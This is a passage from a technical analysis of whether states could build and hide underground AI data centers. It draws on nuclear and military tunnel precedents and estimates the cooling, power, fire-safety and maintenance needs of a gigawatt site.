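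Iran can also start a new site quickly. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes tunnels near Behjatabad, 62 kilometres from both Natanz and Isfahan. Building work first became visible in December 2025, and a new road appeared by January. One tunnel was taking shape by April and another by about June. By November 24 there were at least four active entrances, a wall, checkpoints and what looked like a store for explosives. The first tunnel took shape four or five months after work became visible, which fits the fast assumption of six months for access, but opening an entrance is the easy part of building a large site. One analyst thought it might be a missile base, and the Institute for Science and International Security could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

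### Cheyenne Mountain and the 816 plant

Iran's sites are modest by Cold War standards. The United States built the Cheyenne Mountain Complex near Colorado Springs as a bomb-proof command centre for the air defence of North America. Crews began digging in 1961 and removed 693,000 US tons of granite, an estimated 237,000 cubic metres, which is nearly the same volume as at the DUNE caverns in South Dakota. They built 15 steel buildings inside, mounted on more than a thousand springs to absorb the shock of a nuclear explosion. The centre began operating in 1966, five years after digging started.

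The project cost $142.4 million, or about $1.5 billion in 2026 dollars. That is roughly $6,400 per cubic metre of rock, more than 20 times the price of digging at Sha Tin. Most of the difference comes from what was built inside. At $300 per cubic metre, the excavation would have cost $71 million, about 5% of the total. The complex covers about 5 acres (20,000 square metres) including its tunnels, so a single level could hold at most an estimated 100 MW of computing. Nvidia's chief executive reportedly puts the cost of a gigawatt site at $40 billion or more. Subtracting $11 billion for buildings, power and cooling leaves about $29 billion for chips and servers, or an estimated $3 billion for 100 MW, which is twice the cost of the whole complex.

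China's 816 plant is much bigger and shows how long such projects can take. In 1967, fearing an attack by the Soviet Union or the United States, China began building reactors inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing, to make plutonium for bombs. More than 60,000 people, many of them army engineers, worked on it over the years. They dug out 1.51 million cubic metres of rock to create 104,000 square metres of floor space, including a reactor hall almost 80 metres high. At 200 square metres per megawatt, that space could hold about 520 MW of computing.

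The 816 plant also partly supports the volume estimates. Its builders removed 14.5 cubic metres of rock for each square metre of floor, compared with 12 in the central estimate for a data center. The match is partly coincidence, because the plant combines very tall halls with floors stacked inside them.

Digging at Fuling took about eight years, at an average of 15,700 cubic metres a month. At that rate, excavating a gigawatt data center would take almost 13 years. But the soldiers at Fuling did much of the work with hand-held drills, and modern Chinese crews are far more productive. Crews digging Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou may have removed up to 56,000 cubic metres a month.

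China stopped the 816 project in 1984, with about 85% of the construction and 60% of the installation complete. The danger of war had receded, the country already had other sources of plutonium, and the government wanted to spend its money on the civilian economy. The engineering was feasible, since the Soviet Union ran underground plutonium reactors at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia for decades. But the plant took so long to build that China no longer wanted it, and it is now a tourist attraction. An AI program that needed six years to dig and equip a gigawatt site would run some of the same risk.

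| Site | Floor area | Rock removed | Construction | Computing that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, main hall | 3,250 m² | about 52,000 m³ | 2002 to 2011 | 16 MW |
| Cheyenne Mountain | 20,000 m² with tunnels | 237,000 m³ | 1961 to 1966 | up to 100 MW |
| 816 plant | 104,000 m² | 1.51 million m³ | 1967 to 1984, unfinished | 520 MW |

The last column is an estimate that uses floor area alone and assumes that power and cooling are available. Fordow's rock volume is also an estimate and covers the whole site.

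### Beijing Military City

China's largest known military construction project today is the complex southwest of Beijing that Webster suggested might conceal a data center. Satellite images published by the Financial Times in January 2025 show a site about ten times the size of the Pentagon, where major construction began in mid-2024. An imagery analyst who examined them for the newspaper counted at least 100 cranes and identified deep pits and possible passages linking underground structures.

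The published images do not establish the site's purpose. American officials told the newspaper that they expected a wartime command center for China's leaders, which is plausible given the location and security but is still an intelligence judgement. The data center is Webster's own conjecture, and no published image shows the power lines or cooling plant that would support it.

The large open pits suggest that at least part of the complex is cut-and-cover, because a crew working deep in rock goes in through a tunnel or shaft and leaves the surface above largely undisturbed. Deeper halls could still lie below or beside the pits, and satellite images would not show them.

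### Centrifuges and chips

These sites support the estimate that a determined state can afford the excavation. Iran has built or started at least five tunnel complexes under heavy sanctions, counting Isfahan and Behjatabad, and China paid for 816 when it was a very poor country. None of these governments had to show a profit, and excavation costs do not seem to have stopped any of them. Time was a greater problem. Cheyenne Mountain, the fastest completed project here, took five years, well above the 37 months estimated for a 150 MW data center. Commercial projects such as Tencent's tunnels were quicker, so the estimate is plausible, but a secret military site might easily take longer.

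The comparison with Fordow fails most clearly on power. Iran could run its centrifuges on a supply suited to a large office building. A hall of computers needs perhaps 20 to 200 times as much electricity per square metre, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Even Fordow had a separate utilities building for its transformers and water chillers. Fordow therefore shows that a state can hide a hall for years, but it offers almost no evidence that a state can hide the power supply for a large data center.

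AI chips also become outdated faster than centrifuges. The IR-1 centrifuge is a copy of a Pakistani design that was already old when Iran began work at Fordow, and Iran was still using it there more than a decade after the plant opened. The IR-6 does about eight times as much enrichment work, but a bomb requires the same amount of uranium whichever machine enriches it. Nvidia's chips improved about eightfold in the four years between the H100 and Rubin. A data center that took as long to build as Fordow would miss six to ten generations of chips.

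How much this matters depends on the state's goal. Old chips put it at a severe disadvantage if it wants to compete with the best models elsewhere, but if it only wants to exceed a fixed treaty limit, they remain useful for as long as they run, much like old centrifuges. A strict agreement would also make chips go out of date more slowly, as Parshall assumes, because chipmakers would have less reason to improve them and might not be allowed to. The nuclear comparison therefore fits a world with a strict and lasting agreement better than it fits today's race.

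Both kinds of site may also take a long time to build but need very little time to do their work. Iran Watch estimates that a plant of Fordow's size with modern centrifuges could turn 60% uranium into fuel for five bombs in about two weeks. Starting from natural uranium would take 16 months. A 10 MW data center could exceed the strictest proposed training limit in a day and a half. Once either kind of site is running, it may be too late to act, so inspectors have their best chance during construction.

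### Sites that nobody has found

This section covers only sites that someone found or a government chose to reveal, so it cannot show what share of secret sites stays secret. The public record would look much the same if Iran had another Fordow that no one had noticed.

There are hints of such gaps. The documents seized in Tehran mention a small pilot enrichment plant that was 4% complete in 2002, and Albright and colleagues do not know where it was or how much of it Iran built. In June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but 17 months later the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Diplomats suspect it is in the tunnels there. China kept the 816 plant officially secret until 2002, 35 years after work began, though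 foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it long before.

Finding a tunnel is also much easier than learning what it is for. Analysts spotted the older Natanz complex within weeks of the first clear image, but after 19 years they are still guessing at its purpose. The information about Fordow's purpose probably came from people with access to the project. Iran is an unusually favourable case because Israeli intelligence had penetrated its nuclear program so thoroughly. Inspectors could not count on such good sources in China or Russia, where they would also have many more mines, tunnels and construction sites to rule out.

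## Whether a gigawatt can be powered and cooled below ground

Fordow's centrifuges drew at most about 1 MW. A gigawatt data center draws a thousand times as much, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat within a few metres of the chips. The builder has to bring the power in and take the heat out through a small number of tunnels and shafts. Uncited flows, sizes and temperatures below are estimates.

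### How much water or air the heat needs

One formula governs the cooling:

heat = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Heat is in watts and flow in cubic metres per second. Heat capacity is the energy that warms one cubic metre by 1°C, about 4.2 million joules for water and 1,200 for air. For one gigawatt, with water warming by 10°C and air by 15°C, the flows are:

- water: 1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,200,000 × 10) = 24 cubic metres per second
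- air: 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 15) = 56,000 cubic metres per second

Losses in transformers, batteries and pumps would add 5% to 10% to these figures. The next table applies the formula to the three reference sites, with assumed speeds of 2.5 metres per second for water in pipes and 15 metres per second for air in shafts. Each site also needs a second pipe or shaft of similar size for the return flow.

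| | 10 MW | 150 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, if it carries all the heat | 0.24 m³/s | 3.6 m³/s | 24 m³/s |
| Pipe diameter | 0.35 m | 1.4 m | 3.5 m |
| Air, if it carries all the heat | 560 m³/s | 8,300 m³/s | 56,000 m³/s |
| Shaft diameter | 7 m | 27 m | 69 m |
| Air, if it carries a tenth of the heat | 56 m³/s | 830 m³/s | 5,600 m³/s |
| Shaft diameter | 2 m | 8 m | 22 m |

The largest mines move a few thousand cubic metres of air per second. A 10 MW site could therefore remove its heat with ordinary mine ventilation, but a 150 MW site would already need more air than almost any mine. In a gigawatt site made up of 50 MW halls, each hall would need 2,800 cubic metres per second. In a hall 25 metres wide and 8 metres high, that air would move at 14 metres per second, close to a gale.

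Liquid cooling removes most of this problem. If the racks release only a tenth of their heat into the air, the wind in the hall drops to 1.4 metres per second. But in Schneider Electric's plan for GB200 racks, air carries away 13% of the heat from the GPU racks and presumably all of it from the network racks, or a quarter of the total. A gigawatt data center built this way would still need 14,000 cubic metres of air per second if the warm air had to leave the mountain.

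The warm air can stay inside if fans blow it across coils of cold water a few metres from the racks and send it back cooled, so that water carries all the heat outdoors. The same method works for air-cooled H100s but needs more fans and coils. Outside air is then needed only for breathing, clearing fumes and controlling smoke. Replacing all the air in a gigawatt site's halls every two hours takes about 220 cubic metres per second, which one shaft 4.3 metres wide can supply.

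### Why the rock cannot absorb the heat

Rock conducts heat slowly, so however big the mountain is, only a thin layer around the halls would warm up at first. The floors, walls and roofs of a gigawatt site have a combined area of about 500,000 square metres, so each square metre would have to absorb 2,000 watts. At that rate, the surface of granite with a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree would warm by 20°C in about eight minutes. A 10 MW hall would warm just as quickly, because it has proportionally less surface.

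The rock further away doesn't help much. Suppose the heat could spread instantly through a slab 100 metres thick under the whole 0.4 square kilometres of the site. The slab would still warm by 20°C in less than three weeks. If the operators held the hall surfaces 20°C above the natural temperature of the rock, the walls would be absorbing only about 2.5 MW after a year. In the very long run, the rate at which heat escapes upwards is

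conductivity × area × temperature difference ÷ thickness

For 120 metres of overburden this is 3 × 400,000 × 20 ÷ 120, or 0.2 MW. That is enough for one GB200 rack.

Muratov (2002), in *Подземные АЭС*, a Russian review of underground nuclear power stations, notes that the surrounding rock can absorb a reactor's remaining heat after a shutdown if the amount is small, and otherwise gives operators time to start another cooling system. A reactor's heat falls quickly once it shuts down, but a data center keeps producing heat at full strength until someone turns off the computers.

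### Getting the heat outdoors

The simplest cooling system takes cold water from a river, lake or sea, warms it in heat exchangers and returns it, as Lefdal and Green Mountain do with fjord water. Two tunnels, each 2 kilometres long and 16 square metres in cross-section, would leave ample room for the 3.5-metre-wide pipes. If the loop stayed full and sealed, the weight of the falling water would balance that of the rising water, and the pumps would draw about 4 MW. Lifting the water 100 metres and letting it drain away would take nearly 30 MW more.

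Modern liquid-cooled racks can work with fairly warm water. If river water enters at 15°C and leaves at 35°C, the flow needed for cooling halves to 12 cubic metres per second and the pipes shrink to 2.5 metres. But keeping the fully mixed river within 1°C of its natural temperature at a gigawatt takes a river flow of 240 cubic metres per second, which rules out most mountain streams. A 150 MW site needs a river flow of 36 cubic metres per second.

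River temperature also varies by season. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reports that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb program, proposed running the country's first plutonium reactor at 170 to 190 MW in winter but only 140 to 150 MW in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. A data center without chillers might also have to reduce power in hot summer weather, although its operators could avoid this by installing enough spare pumps and heat exchangers.

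Without a large body of water, the builder has to put cooling equipment on the surface and run the same pipes up to it. Evaporating water to remove a gigawatt of heat would use about 0.42 cubic metres per second, or 13 million cubic metres a year. That is a fifth of what all American data centers used directly in 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 17.4 billion gallons. Air-cooled chillers use almost no water but need tens of thousands of cubic metres of air per second. Supplying that air outdoors takes only electricity for the fans, but burying the chillers would mean moving it all underground, which is the problem that liquid cooling had solved.

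### Cables, transformers and generators

The reference gigawatt site draws 1,400 MW including its chillers. With cold river water and Lefdal's efficiency, the total would be about 1,150 MW. Roughly 1,100 MW would go underground in either case. The current in each of the three cables of a circuit is

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

It makes sense to bring the power in at high voltage and step it down near the halls, because this takes far fewer cables. At 33 kilovolts, a common voltage inside large industrial sites, 1,100 MW would require 19,000 amps and about 28 circuits, or more than 80 cables. At 400 kilovolts, the current is only 1,600 amps. Two circuits could carry it, and a third as a spare would bring the total to nine cables, each about 15 centimetres thick.

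Four transformers of about 400 MW each would leave one spare. Each could weigh around 300 tonnes, which would be difficult to move down a ramp that falls one metre in eight. The builder could use sets of three smaller transformers, dig a gentler ramp, or leave this first stage on the surface and accept the 80 cables. About 550 small transformers of 2 MW each would stand close to the computers. These can be dry types that contain no oil, which removes one source of fire.

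The central estimate of floor area already includes the small transformers, switchboards and batteries. The next table gives the additional rock to be excavated for everything else, assuming the shafts pass through 120 metres of overburden.

| For a gigawatt site | Rock |
|---|---|
| Two water tunnels, 2 km each | 64,000 m³ |
| Two cable tunnels, 1 km each | 32,000 m³ |
| Cavern for high-voltage transformers and switchgear | 30,000 m³ |
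| Four air and smoke shafts, 6 m wide | 14,000 m³ |
| **Total** | **140,000 m³** |

This is about 6% of the 2.4 million cubic metres in the central estimate, and digging it would cost $42 million at $300 per cubic metre. It doesn't raise the estimate, which already includes 800,000 cubic metres for tunnels and shafts. Removing all the heat in air would be possible, but nobody with access to water would choose it, because it would need nearly 150 shafts 8 metres wide. Digging those would add about 900,000 cubic metres, and driving the air through them might take 160 MW of fan power.

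Backup generators are much harder to bury than cables. A diesel engine takes in about 1.5 cubic metres of air per second for each megawatt it generates, so backing up the full 1,400 MW would require about 2,100 cubic metres of air per second for combustion alone. The exhaust comes out at several hundred degrees and takes up more than twice that volume. One day of operation would require about 8,400 cubic metres of diesel, and storing it under a mountain would endanger the people inside.

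A training site whose computers can stop during a power cut needs far less backup, because the generators have to run only the pumps, controls, lights and smoke fans. If those take 5% of the total power, 70 MW of generators would be enough, and they would need about 100 cubic metres of air per second, which the four shafts in the table could supply. Keeping the full set of generators on the surface is even easier, but bombs could then reach them.

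Generating all the power underground would be a much bigger project. A nuclear plant releases about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, so a reactor supplying 1,400 MW would add 2,800 MW of heat and triple the total to be removed. The largest underground nuclear power station that Muratov describes, at Chooz in France, produced 275 MW, and its builders left the turbines and generators on the surface. Muratov proposes a 300 MW plant using ship reactors in four halls, each 12 metres wide, 16 metres high and 100 metres long. Supplying 1,400 MW would take almost five of these plants, and none had been built when Muratov wrote.

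### Hydropower stations as a precedent for power

Underground hydropower stations settle most doubts about running the electrical equipment below ground. Each of the two machine halls at Baihetan contains 8,000 MW of generators, several times what a gigawatt data center would draw. Engineers have installed large transformers, switchgear and high-voltage cables underground at such stations for decades.

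Underground hydropower halls are a much weaker precedent for cooling. Large generators lose only 1% to 1.5% of the power they receive as heat, so a hall at Baihetan must remove only about 80 to 120 MW. A gigawatt data center releases around ten times as much heat, though its electrical capacity is an eighth of the hall's.

A data center would be well placed next to a hydropower station, which has both power and water. With a fall of 100 metres, generating 1,150 MW takes about 1,300 cubic metres of water per second, more than 50 times the 24 needed for cooling. If all that water also carried away the heat, it would warm by only about 0.2°C. Even with a fall of 1,000 metres, five times as much water would pass through the turbines as the cooling needs. The drawback is that in dry seasons the station may be unable to run at full power for months.

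### Zheleznogorsk as a precedent for heat

The Soviet plutonium reactors at Zheleznogorsk released several gigawatts of heat inside a mountain for decades. The government decided in February 1950 to build the plant in the rock beside the Yenisei River. *Plant inside the Mountain* (2020), an article from the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, quotes the letter accompanying the project documents. The letter recommended the site because it was far from enemy air bases, allowed 200 to 230 metres of rock above the buildings and had enough river water for the plant.

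Diakov reports that each of the three reactors was designed to produce 1,450 MW of heat and was later raised to 2,000 MW. Together they could release 4,350 MW as designed and 6,000 MW after the increases, about four to six times the heat of a gigawatt data center. Diakov bases these figures on memoirs and historical documents and gives an uncertainty of about 5% for the raised power levels. The first two reactors were cooled by river water that passed through once and flowed back out. The third had a closed cooling circuit and also supplied the town with heat and electricity.

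The first reactor started in August 1958, eight and a half years after the decision. According to Rosatom, the second followed in 1961 and the third in 1964. Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom expands fuel reprocessing complex* describes this as a record pace. More than 65,000 prisoners and 100,000 soldiers worked on the tunnels and the 3,500 rooms inside. There is no firm figure for the excavated volume, only a comparison from the 1970s with the Moscow metro, which then had about 150 kilometres of line. Twin tunnels of ordinary size over that length would make roughly 8 million cubic metres, not counting stations. If the comparison is roughly right, the complex needed over three times as much digging as the central estimate for a gigawatt data center, though much of it was for a chemical plant and other work that a data center doesn't need.

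Rosatom also reports that the ventilation system could supply several million cubic metres of air an hour, or on the order of 1,000 cubic metres per second. That is well above what a water-cooled data center needs but about a fiftieth of what an air-cooled one would need. In winter, heaters in the intake channels warmed the incoming air.

An important weakness of this precedent is that reactors can use much hotter water than computers can. Diakov reports that an older Soviet reactor, at the Mayak plant in the Urals, used 7,000 cubic metres of water an hour and discharged it at 95°C while producing an average of 600 MW. The cooling formula gives a temperature rise of about 74°C. If the Zheleznogorsk reactors warmed their water by the same amount, all three running at 2,000 MW each needed only about 19 cubic metres per second in total. A data center that warms its water by 10°C needs 24 cubic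 metres per second to remove one gigawatt. It would therefore need pipes of a similar size to carry away about a sixth of the heat.

The heat at Zheleznogorsk also came from three compact reactor cores, whereas a gigawatt data center at the densities in Schneider Electric's plan would have about 6,500 GPU racks and as many network racks, spread over 20 halls. Cooling them would take thousands of hoses and valves, any of which can leak onto expensive electronics. Surface data centers have this problem too, and the main difference underground is that a large leak is harder to drain.

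The first two reactors closed in 1992, and the third, ADE-2, ran until 2010. Nuclear Engineering International's *Historic ADE-2 reactor transformation underway* reports that crews have begun dismantling ADE-2 and the underground power plant beside it. The cooling worked for more than half a century in total, much longer than any AI chip will be useful.

### Fire, smoke and failed pumps

Smoke is probably the worst danger to the people inside. In August 2020 a fire at the underground Srisailam hydropower station in southern India killed nine workers, and thick smoke held back the rescuers. A data center has less oil than a power station but many more batteries. Running a gigawatt of computers on batteries for five minutes takes 83 megawatt-hours. In September 2025 a lithium battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down 647 public systems and took about 22 hours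 to put out, even though firefighters could approach from the street.

The usual precautions are to keep batteries in separate rooms behind fire walls, give each hall its own smoke extraction and provide exits in two directions. In a hall 400 metres long with doors only at the ends, someone in the middle has to walk 200 metres, which takes over three minutes in smoke. Passages to the next hall every 100 metres cut the longest walk to 50 metres. Twenty halls would need 57 passages, which at about 300 cubic metres each would add only 17,000 cubic metres of excavation. Mines also use sealed refuge rooms with their own air supply, which would suit a site whose ramp takes a quarter of an hour to climb on foot.

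Water could destroy the equipment faster than fire. If the main 3.5-metre pipe broke and emptied into one hall, the water would rise by 14 centimetres a minute and be a metre deep in seven minutes. Such a flood is impossible if the river water goes no further than heat exchangers near the entrance and a separate loop of limited volume cools the halls. Groundwater would enter more slowly, but it could flood a site below the water table if a power cut outlasted the pumps' backup supply.

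A cooling pump failure leaves even less time. If all the heat went into the halls' air, the temperature would rise by half a degree per second. In practice the metal and coolant would absorb some of the heat, but the computers would still have to shut down within a minute or two. The water tanks in Schneider Electric's 7.4 MW design can absorb the full load for about five minutes with a 10°C rise. A gigawatt site would need 7,700 cubic metres of water for the same protection. The chips switch off automatically when they overheat, so the site would probably lose a day of training rather than be ruined.

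### Repairs at a gigawatt

Constant repairs would be manageable underground, though they are a reason to doubt a seabed site. A site with 670,000 H100s would have about 320 interruptions a day at the failure rate that Teague and colleagues quote for Meta's H100s. If each took one technician an hour, including the walk, about 13 technicians would have to be at work at any moment. With electricians, plumbers, guards and supervisors, the site might have a few hundred people inside at once, and mines and hydropower projects often have more.

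Replacing the hardware is a larger job, but the tunnels can handle that traffic too. Changing all 13,000 racks in six months would require moving about 72 in and 72 out each day. At eight racks to a truck, that is nine deliveries a day, compared with about 250 truckloads of rock a day during excavation. The shortage of exits affects safety much more than supply.

Software running one job across all 670,000 chips would have to recover from a fault every few minutes, whether the site was above or below ground. Operators would need spare racks already running so that the job could continue while someone walked to the failed part.

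### One gigawatt hall or several smaller blocks

A single large hall with many floors would keep the cables short and need fewer pillars, but it would expose every computer to the same fire, flood or zone of bad rock. The 20-hall layout is safer because it can be divided into seven blocks, six of 150 MW and one of 100 MW, each with its own pipes, transformers, batteries and exits. An accident in one block would then shut down at most 15% of the computing capacity, and the other blocks could keep running during the cleanup.

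Each 150 MW block needs 3.6 cubic metres of cooling water per second, carried in pipes 1.4 metres wide that workers can lift and weld with ordinary equipment. A burst pipe would take about 46 minutes, instead of seven minutes, to fill one hall to a depth of a metre. At 33 kilovolts, four or five circuits would supply each block.

Separating the blocks requires more excavation. If each of the seven blocks had its own service tunnel, 2 kilometres long and 25 square metres in cross-section, with a fire wall between the pipes and the cables, the tunnels would require 350,000 cubic metres of excavation, compared with 96,000 for the shared ones. At $300 per cubic metre, the difference would cost $76 million, or 0.3% of the price of a gigawatt site. Even though they also need longer fibre links, separate blocks are clearly the better choice for a gigawatt site.

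### Which limits are physical

The heat has to be removed from the rock, however large the budget. A gigawatt site needs either a large river, lake or sea nearby or a gigawatt of cooling plant in the open air. It also needs more than 1,100 MW of reliable electricity, from a strong grid or a large power station. These two requirements exclude most of the world's mountains, including many with ideal granite. They exclude far fewer at 150 MW, where a modest river and a connection of about 200 MW are enough.

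Most of the remaining obstacles are costs, and they are small by the standards of AI. Four kilometres of large pipe would cost $40 million at an assumed $10,000 per metre, and three high-voltage circuits would cost perhaps $15 million. With $42 million of digging, the connections through the rock would add about $0.1 million per megawatt, a small part of the estimated $5.3 million per megawatt for going underground. Burying the generators and high-voltage transformers as well would cost more, and burying the chillers would cost far more.

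Studies of nuclear plants also suggest that building underground adds moderately to cost and construction time. Muratov cites foreign studies in which an underground nuclear plant costs 25% to 40% more than one on the surface, excluding the cost of dismantling it, and takes a year and a half to two years longer to build. Muratov was arguing in favour of such plants, so the true figures may be higher. The cost increase is somewhat above the 20% estimated for a gigawatt data center, but the delay is shorter than the four years estimated for the data center, partly because a reactor needs a much smaller cavern and already takes a long time to build on the surface.
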